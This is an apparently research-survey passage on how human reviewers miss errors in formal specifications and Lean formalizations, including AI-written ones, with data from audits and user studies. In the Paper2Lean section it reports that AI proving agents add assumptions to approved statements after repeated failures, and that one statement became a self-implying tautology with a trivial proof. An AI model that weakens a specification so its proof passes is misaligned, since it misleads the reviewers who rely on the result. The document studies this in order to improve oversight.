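Some errors happen because a reviewer misunderstands the formula itself, before she compares it with its purpose. Greenman and colleagues studied such misunderstandings over two years with students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic. They began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed.

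People often misread the word "until". In linear temporal logic, "x until y" guarantees that y eventually happens, but many people think x could hold forever. About half of the 57 students in the second round of the study made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 students in the fourth. Only two of the researchers did, but each researcher answered only a random selection of the questions.

Suppose a requirement is "the door stays locked until someone enters the code", and the specification is "locked until code". If nobody ever enters the code, the door should stay locked forever, but the formula is false unless someone eventually enters the code. A reviewer who misreads "until" will approve the formula. The mistake will probably be found anyway, because a model checker will reject a correct lock and show a run in which nobody enters the code.

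The other misreading is harder to notice afterwards. A formula with no "always" in front of it is evaluated only at the first state, but people often read it as a permanent rule. One question used the formula "red → after after after red", where "after" refers to the next state. It means that if the red light is on in the first state, it's on in the fourth. Many people thought it meant that *whenever* the light is on, it's on again three states later. When the researchers translated formulas into English, four of their five mistakes of this kind were on this formula.

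In the example of the alarm and the valve, the corresponding mistake would be writing "alarm → eventually closed" without "always". If the alarm is silent at the first moment, this formula places no requirement on the valve, even if the alarm sounds a second later. A reviewer who reads the formula as if "always" were there will think the specification is correct, and the model checker will accept a faulty controller.

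People made fewer mistakes when reading formulas than when writing them. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% or 24% wrong, depending on the round, and researchers got 15% wrong. When translating English into formulas, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%. The difference is encouraging for people who only review what an AI has written. But the study used questions that had exposed misunderstandings in the first round, so the rates don't apply to formulas in general. Each question also covered a single short formula, and participants had no software to check it.

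Siu and colleagues reanalysed a different part of this study, in which people judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong, except in one of the three rounds, when they judged sequences that violated the formula. This is weak support for affirmation bias, since it depends on one comparison in a small group.

Older research on Z, another specification language, found similar problems. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on habits from everyday language instead of following the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the kind of training did. In a later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations.

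### Readers of other specification languages

There is much less evidence about the languages now used to check AI-written code and proofs. Greenman's students worked with an extension of Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, and some of their mistakes came from its syntax. One student wrote a rule for a blinking light that contained "Red after (not Red)". This looks like ordinary English, but "after" refers to the next state, and the language adds an invisible "and" before it. The whole formula therefore required the light to be both on and off at once. Alloy's maintainers agreed to stop the language from adding "and" between terms on the same line.

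Kaufman and Murali provide the closest recent evidence on postconditions, which are also central to Dafny. Their participants recognised correct assertions much more often than wrong ones, which looks like affirmation bias, but the results for individual functions give a different impression.

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Find the items that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
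| Check whether any two numbers are close together | 77% | 82% |
| Match parentheses | 18% | 18% |
| Check a condition on three integers | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, people accepted the correct and the wrong assertion about equally often, so they had almost no sensitivity. But their criteria varied widely, from accepting nearly everything for shared items to rejecting nearly everything for parentheses. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, and the researchers chose these three functions because accuracy on the correct and wrong versions differed most. Still, the results suggest that average leniency depends on which specifications people see, and that people are very suspicious of some sound ones.

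The wrong assertion for shared items resembles the faulty Lean specification for removing duplicates. The assertion required the result to equal a sorted list of the items in the first list that were also in the second and appeared exactly once in the result. If the number 1 appears twice in the first list and is also in the second, the sorted list contains 1 twice, so a correct answer with no duplicates fails the assertion. This happens because the condition about appearing once applies to the result and not to the sorted list.

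Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other developers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. The developers often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works when a clause is plainly missing, but less well when a clause is present but subtly wrong. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example on which it failed, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. People who suspect nothing may therefore never try the example that would have revealed the error.

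Several recent studies involve Dafny or Lean but don't measure how well people check specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students wrote Dafny specifications with and without an AI tool. They did better with the tool, but they also had test cases that would pass only if the specification was right, so the study couldn't show whether they would have spotted a wrong one by reading it.

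*LeanSide* (2026) describes 27 sessions with students who didn't know enough Lean to write a proof. The students wrote mathematical arguments in ordinary language, the system translated them into Lean and back into English, and the researchers asked the students whether the result matched what they had meant. An advantage of this method is that the students know their intended meaning better than anyone, but their opinion that a translation is faithful doesn't show that it is.

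*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which hasn't been run yet. Readers would answer questions about five specifications, each written both in Lean and in a less common logical language. One specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of reading it. Searches of recent preprints found no comparable experiment on readers of TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many interacting parts. Audits of formalized theorems provide better evidence about errors in Lean than any of these studies.

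### Why high ratings don't show that people would catch errors

Researchers who build tools to generate specifications often ask people to rate the results. For *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students trained in Frama-C to rate specifications for 14 C functions from real projects. Each function had five specifications, four from AI tools and one written by people, and the raters didn't know which was which. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

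| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The ratings for SpecSyn, SpecGen and the human-written specifications did not differ significantly, which is a good result for the two tools. The study also shows that raters notice very weak specifications, such as most of AutoSpec's. But it doesn't show how many errors they would catch, because the researchers didn't plant any faults or ask the raters to find them.

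A rating also summarises a whole specification, so one missing clause may hardly lower it. A specification with nine good clauses might deserve a 4 for helping someone understand a program, even if it lacks a tenth clause that matters for safety. That omission alone might be enough reason for a reviewer not to approve the specification.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the raters missed real differences. In a separate test, a verifier could prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties using SpecSyn's specifications and only 475 using SpecGen's, but the raters gave the two tools about the same scores. The gap may have been smaller on the functions the raters saw, which were only those for which every tool had produced a specification. In another test, SpecSyn's specifications recovered on average about 76% of what the human-written reference specifications required, yet the raters scored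 the two equally high.

The raters apparently saw each specification next to the code, without a separate statement of the requirement, so they would have had to infer the intended behaviour from the code. A specification that copied a bug from the code, like the misled ones in Wang's study, could therefore get a high rating.

Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted or rejected assertions and also rated how completely each one captured the function's behaviour. Correct assertions received an average rating of 2.66 and wrong ones 2.35, a statistically significant but small difference. The same people accepted about half of the wrong assertions, which the average ratings alone would not reveal.

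### Whether the author of a specification matters

The SpecSyn study comes closest to an experiment on authorship, because its raters judged some specifications written by people and others written by AI. But the raters didn't know the source, so the study couldn't test whether knowing it would change their ratings. It can show only that these raters found specifications from the two best tools about as good as human ones.

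Non-exhaustive searches of recent preprints found no experiment that varied the *stated* author of a formal specification. Kaufman and Murali's participants all judged AI-written assertions. The experiments by Siu and Hurley weren't about authorship, and people still missed many invalid specifications. So when a reviewer approves a faulty specification, AI authorship isn't necessarily the reason. Sensitivity was similar in Hurley's and Kaufman's experiments, which fits this, but the experiments differed in language, task and participants, so they can't show that authorship makes no difference.

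The experiments with labels on ordinary code may not generalize to specifications either. Programmers can usually read code fairly well and can run it. Many people find formal specifications hard to judge, so they may rely more on what they know about the author, just as people judging unfamiliar trivia rely on how easy it is to read.

An AI label could also make reviewers miss many more invalid specifications with little effect on their overall accuracy. Suppose reviewers, like Hurley's participants, catch 65% of invalid specifications and accept 65% of valid ones. If an AI label made them more lenient by half a standard deviation, they would catch only about 45% of the invalid ones and accept about 81% of the valid ones. With equal numbers of valid and invalid specifications, their overall accuracy would fall only from 65% to 63%.

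## Errors that human review missed in formalized statements

Most of the people who did little better than guessing in the laboratory were new to the logic they were checking, but audits of real formalization projects show that experienced reviewers miss errors too. In an audit, researchers recheck formal statements by another method, such as an AI search for errors or an attempt to prove the statement. An audit gives only a minimum count of the errors that reviewers missed, because the second check may also miss some.

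### Theorems that people formalized by hand

The clearest case involves statements that people wrote, so AI authorship can't explain the missed errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains Lean translations of the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading mathematics journal. The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months, without proofs, and reviewed each one in depth after writing it, checking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. Its members had used Lean before and covered a range of mathematical fields.

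The researchers then ran three AI audits on every statement, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again. They asked the models to find subtle errors, and suggested testing special cases and looking for an easy proof or disproof, since a deep theorem with an easy proof is probably misstated. People checked whatever the models reported. The audits found nothing mathematically significant in 32 statements. In 11, they found mistakes in the team's formalization. In the other seven, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true.

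Human review missed formalization mistakes in 22% of the statements. Browning and colleagues don't describe these 11 mistakes, but they list the slips in the published papers, most of them trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound on a probability, and the bound includes a factor of log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, this factor is 0, so the theorem would make the probability zero or less, although it is always positive. The paper needed to require ℓ ≥ 2. Another theorem holds only for n ≥ 3, but the paper didn't exclude n = 2.

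The list covers nine papers. Human review had caught the slips in two of them, and the journal's referees had presumably missed them in all nine. Specialists tend to supply missing conditions without noticing, because they know which cases the author has in mind. Reviewers may have read the formal statements just as charitably, but Lean checks a statement exactly as written.

The team had also started with the theorems that were easiest to state. It rated how hard each paper's main statement was to formalize, from 1 to 5, and 36 of the 50 papers got a 1, meaning that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already had all the needed definitions. The harder papers might well have produced more mistakes.

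The 32 statements that passed the AI audits may also be wrong. By 2 October 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody had found another misformalization since the release. This is some further evidence that the statements are right, but a proof can't show that a statement is as strong as the one in the paper, only that it is true. A team with three clean AI reports also has less reason to reread a statement, which is how omission errors happen.

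### What a count of corrections shows

The Formal Conjectures repository of mathematical problems had 3,604 statements on the same date. Browning and colleagues report that its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. These figures don't give the share of statements that were wrong, because the 511 counts fixes, not wrong statements.

In principle, 511 fixes could correspond to far fewer than 511 faulty statements or to many more. One fix can correct several statements that share a faulty definition. One statement can also need several fixes, for example if someone restores a missing hypothesis and someone else later notices a wrong quantifier, or if the first fix introduces a new error.

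The count also leaves out errors that nobody has found. Many of the problems are open, so there may be no proof to compare the statement with, and people may notice an error only when someone solves the faulty version suspiciously easily. Popular problems will get more scrutiny than obscure ones. The number of fixes could rise because the statements are getting worse, or equally because more people, or better AI systems, are checking them.

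The count shows that errors in statements the repository had already accepted are common enough to need regular repair. But it doesn't separate statements that people wrote from any that an AI drafted, so it can't show whether reviewers treat the two differently.

### Complete proofs of the wrong statement

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns a whole research paper into a Lean project. Some agents extract the paper's definitions and theorems and write them in Lean. Another compares each formal statement with the source and sends it back for repair if the two don't match. Others then write the proofs. The researchers ran the system on 20 papers about mathematical optimization, and all 20 projects compiled with complete proofs.

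Four experts in optimization with Lean experience then compared the statements with the papers. Each expert read five papers and cross-audited five that a colleague had read, so two people examined every paper. The study reports that they judged 21 of 494 statements unfaithful, from seven of the 20 papers, but its results for each paper add up to 24 of 497. The number of Lean files is also 494, which may explain the difference. The share is between 4% and 5% on either count.

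One of the unfaithful statements comes from a remark about a path that a system follows over time. Earlier results in the source paper show that the path converges "weakly", a loose kind of convergence in infinite-dimensional spaces. The remark says that if certain weakly convergent sequences also converge in the ordinary sense, meaning that their distance from the limit shrinks to zero, then so does the path. The AI's version leaves out the path and states only that this condition on the sequences implies itself. Its proof is a single word, the name of a function that returns its input.

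The checking agent had passed this statement. The source introduces the remark with "by a similar argument", so a reader has to work out which argument and path the author means. Someone who looked only at the remark and its translation would find the condition in both.

Another unfaithful statement is harder to spot. The source theorem is that a system's speed never increases and falls faster than 1/t. The AI's version adds several assumptions, including that the velocity tends to zero. The source paper proves these facts along the way, so the formal theorem assumes part of what it should prove. A reader who recognises the assumptions from the paper might see nothing wrong with them.

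The system's design makes such errors more likely. If the proving agents fail repeatedly, they may add assumptions to a statement that the checking agent has already approved. Sometimes the addition is justified. In another paper, the agents added the assumption that successive steps of an algorithm get closer together. The source theorem doesn't list this assumption, but its proof uses it "by hypothesis", and the experts accepted the addition. A reviewer therefore has to check how the paper's own proof uses each new assumption rather than reject them all.

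The AI checker and the proofs missed these errors, and human reviewers found them, so the study doesn't measure what people miss. Two experts examined each paper, and the number of errors the second expert added could have come close to measuring this. But Bai and colleagues report only the joint result. Browning's team ran a further audit after its own review, but nobody did so here, so the true number of errors may be higher.

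### What reading finds and what proving finds

In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared human review with attempted proofs on the same specifications. They used AI models to write Lean files for 3,037 programming exercises from LeetCode. Each file has a precondition, a program and two versions of the postcondition. The declarative version states what counts as a correct answer, and the executable version is a test that a computer can run on a particular answer. They then tried to prove that the two versions agree on every valid input.

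They kept 300 of the exercises as a test set and checked these more thoroughly. One researcher with Lean experience compared every file with its exercise, without AI help, and recorded an error only with an example that exposed it and a corrected file. The team also proved that each of the 300 programs satisfies its postcondition.

The paper reports errors in 22 of the 300 exercises, 21 found during the review and one during an attempt to prove a program correct. One exercise had errors in two places, so there were 23 errors in total. Ten were in programs, ten in postconditions and three in preconditions. That makes 13 specification errors, but the paper's comparison of review with proof attempts covers 14. The extra one is probably an executable postcondition that compares distances using rounded decimal numbers, since the comparison includes it and the breakdown of the 23 errors lists none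 in that part of the file.

The review alone found nine of the 14 specification errors, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found three. For each of the nine that only the review found, the team had already proved that the two versions of the postcondition agreed. Those proofs couldn't reveal the errors because both versions were wrong in the same way.

The reviewer had passed the two errors that only the proof attempts found. One of them was a matter of grouping. The clause had the form

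for every i, i < n → A ↔ B,

and a reader would naturally take it to mean that for every position i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups it differently, as (i < n → A) ↔ B. For a position beyond n, the part in brackets is automatically true, just as the faulty alarm rule was at any moment without an alarm. B would then have to be true as well, even though there is nothing at that position for it to describe. No answer could satisfy the postcondition, although the text looks right.

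Like a misread "until", this error would eventually be discovered, because no program can be proved correct against a specification that rejects every answer.

The overlap between the errors found by review and those found by proof attempts allows a rough estimate of how many specification errors both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Review found 12 errors and the proof attempts found five, including three that review had also found. That gives an estimated total of 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, or about six that nobody found. The calculation assumes that the two methods find errors independently, but they are suited to different errors, which reduces the overlap and pushes the estimate up. It also leaves out errors that neither method can detect, which makes the estimate too low.

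No human reviewed the other 2,737 exercises. Across the full set, attempts to prove that the two postconditions agree exposed errors in 31 files (1.0%) that had all passed the tests and the AI judges. In the test set, the reviewer found specification errors at about four times that rate. The unreviewed files probably contain more errors, and Wang and colleagues say that someone needs to review a sample of them.

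In a separate check, two reviewers examined 100 specifications that the researchers' trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They found ten errors, all in preconditions that left out a limit on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. Both reviewers read 20 of the specifications and agreed on every one, including two errors. Each error came with a specific input that the specification wrongly allowed, which left little room for disagreement.

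### How far reviewers agree about mathematics

Reviewers agree much less about whether a mathematical statement has been formalized faithfully. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Three people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science, two of whom co-wrote the paper, scored samples of the translations from 0 to 10 without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. A score of 9 or 10 counted as faithful.

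On a random sample of 59 translations from one system, any two reviewers reached the same verdict between 76% and 91% of the time. On 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected, they agreed only 70% to 75% of the time, which is not far above chance. On nearly the same set, one reviewer called 67% of the translations unfaithful and another 73%, and two people judging at random at those rates would agree on about 58% of items. The rejected translations were presumably harder to classify than average, so the lower figures don't describe ordinary review.

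The reviewers disagreed partly about what counts as a faithful translation. A textbook exercise asked students to show that a certain map is an injective homomorphism (it preserves the group operation and never sends two different elements to the same element). The Lean translation stated only that the map is injective, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. One reviewer gave this translation a 10, and the others gave it a 7 and a 6.

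In other cases, a reviewer plainly missed an error. One exercise concerned a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and asked for a proof that it contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity. One reviewer scored the translation 10, while the other two rejected it with scores of 5 and 2.

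Majority voting missed errors too, and Lean checks showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One left out the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. Another was a claim that a group has the same structure as something no group can match.

In the third case, the textbook assumed that an infinite series converges, but the translation used a similar-looking Mathlib term, `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires the series to converge in whatever order its terms are added. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but reordering its terms can change the total, so it doesn't qualify. The formal statement therefore covers fewer series than the textbook's. Two of the three reviewers gave it a 10, and both AI judges accepted it.

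In the `HasSum` error, the matrix inverse and the misgrouped clause in *AuxSpec*, every part of the original seems to be present in the translation, and the fault lies in what a name or symbol means in Lean. The clause-by-clause comparison that Kaufman and Murali's developers often used would miss all three errors.

These cases also affect how researchers should grade an AI auditor. Zhang and colleagues ran an AI review on the 69 rejected translations, with Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol. It found 47 of the 57 errors the human majority had identified. It also flagged four of the 12 translations the majority considered faithful. Those four count as false alarms when measured against the human majority, but Lean confirmed errors in two of them.

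### Why the error rates can't be compared

Putting the audits side by side might suggest that people make more mistakes than machines, or that reviewers check AI work more carefully.

| Audit | Who wrote the statements | What they had already passed | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | People | In-depth human review | AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements |
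| Bai and colleagues | AI agents | AI check and complete proofs | Experts found 21 of 494 statements unfaithful |
| Wang and colleagues | AI models | Tests and AI judges | Review and proof attempts found 14 specification errors in 300 exercises |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI systems | Majority of three human reviewers | Lean checks confirmed at least three errors |

The error rates for the *Annals* theorems and *Paper2Lean* aren't directly comparable. Human review missed mistakes in 22% of the *Annals* statements. In *Paper2Lean*, people found errors that AI checks had missed in 4% of statements. The first figure would be higher if it included the mistakes that the *Annals* team caught in its own review, and the second might have been higher if someone had run three AI audits after the expert review.

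The comparison also depends on the unit of counting. *Paper2Lean* counts every definition, lemma and remark, many of them simple, while Browning's team formalized only main theorems. Counting by paper reverses the ranking, since 35% of the *Paper2Lean* papers contained at least one unfaithful statement and 22% of the *Annals* papers contained a formalization mistake. This comparison isn't fair either, because a paper with 25 formalized items has more chances to contain an error than a paper with one.

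The material also ranges in difficulty from programming exercises to recent research in number theory, and the reviewers differ greatly in skill. *AuxSpec* had one reader for 300 files, while the *Annals* team had specialists in several fields and consulted the original authors when a paper was unclear.

Standards for what counts as an error differ too. The *Annals* team corrected slips in the source to match what the author presumably meant. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as defective, nine of them false as written. Reviewers might disagree about whether to translate such a statement literally or repair it. In three cases, Claude Opus 5.5 added a missing condition while GPT-6 Astra translated the statement literally, and the AI judge preferred the literal version each time.

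The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows the true number of errors in any of these collections. Suppose that 20% of the statements in each of two collections are wrong. An audit that catches 90% of the errors in one will report an error rate of 18%, while an audit that catches 20% of the errors in the other will report 4%. *AuxSpec* may contain a small example of this. Its reviewer and proofs found errors in 9.7% of the easy exercises and 5.5% of the hard ones. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but errors in hard exercises may also be harder to find.

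False alarms cause a similar problem if researchers count an auditor's rejections without confirming them. Zhang and colleagues calculate what share of a judge's rejections are real errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when the writer gets 30% of translations wrong. That share falls to 8% when the writer gets only 1% wrong. Similarly, in their data, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the AI review classified only four as real errors. A human auditor of a very accurate writer would also face many false alarms, and might miss more of the rare real errors, as people do with rare targets in visual searches.

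In a fair comparison, people and AI systems would formalize the same source statements. The researchers would agree beforehand on how to treat defective sources, and would remove comments and formatting that reveal the author. The same reviewers would judge both sets, with equal time and without knowing who wrote what. Afterwards, every formalized statement would go through the same further checks, including attempts to prove and disprove it and a search for cases it wrongly allows.

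The researchers would also need to plant errors so that they know exactly how many there are. The most useful result would be the share of errors that reviewers catch in each set, along with the share of sound statements they reject. Existing audits come closest to measuring how often each author makes errors, which is a separate matter. To measure a label effect, the researchers would also have to vary the stated author.

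### A screen for checking translations

Better tools might help reviewers in the meantime. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library and workflow for formalizing research in economics and computation, meant for researchers who don't know Lean. An AI agent writes the Lean code, and Lean checks the proofs. The code for one paper can exceed a hundred thousand lines, so the workflow puts the paper's own definitions and theorem statements, without proofs, in one short file. People only need to check that file against the paper.

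Reviewers use a dashboard to compare the paper's statements with the Lean versions and record their verdicts. An AI judge separately checks that every statement in the paper has a formal counterpart and that each translation is accurate. Garg considers translation the step where formalization errors are most common. He also warns that the check still depends on people who can read Lean, which limits the dashboard's usefulness to the researchers it is meant for.

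Of the 20 papers the library had fully formalized by July 2026, 14 were Garg's own. An author is well placed to notice that a formal theorem isn't the one he proved. But he may also read his intended meaning into it, much as the *Annals* papers left out conditions that seemed obvious to their authors.

Reviewers still need to look beyond the short file because the shared library behind it contains definitions that no person has validated. A statement that uses one of them can be wrong even if it looks correct. Displaying the relevant definitions beside each statement might help, though it did little for an AI judge. GPT-5.2 still rejected the same eight of 16 translations that people considered faithful after Zhang and colleagues gave it the Mathlib definitions that each translation used.

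An English back-translation, made by a model that hasn't seen the source, could make such a screen more useful to people who can't read Lean. Back-translations helped Amster's AI judges, but the experiment didn't include human reviewers. Garg lists his paper's contributions as the library, the workflow and the first set of formalized papers, and doesn't list an experiment on error detection. A direct test would give reviewers statements with planted errors, with and without the back-translation, and compare how many errors each group caught and how many false alarms it raised.

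Some of the planted errors should depend on the meaning of a Lean term. If the model translated `HasSum` as "the series converges", the back-translation would match the textbook exactly, and a reviewer who relied on it would approve the faulty statement.
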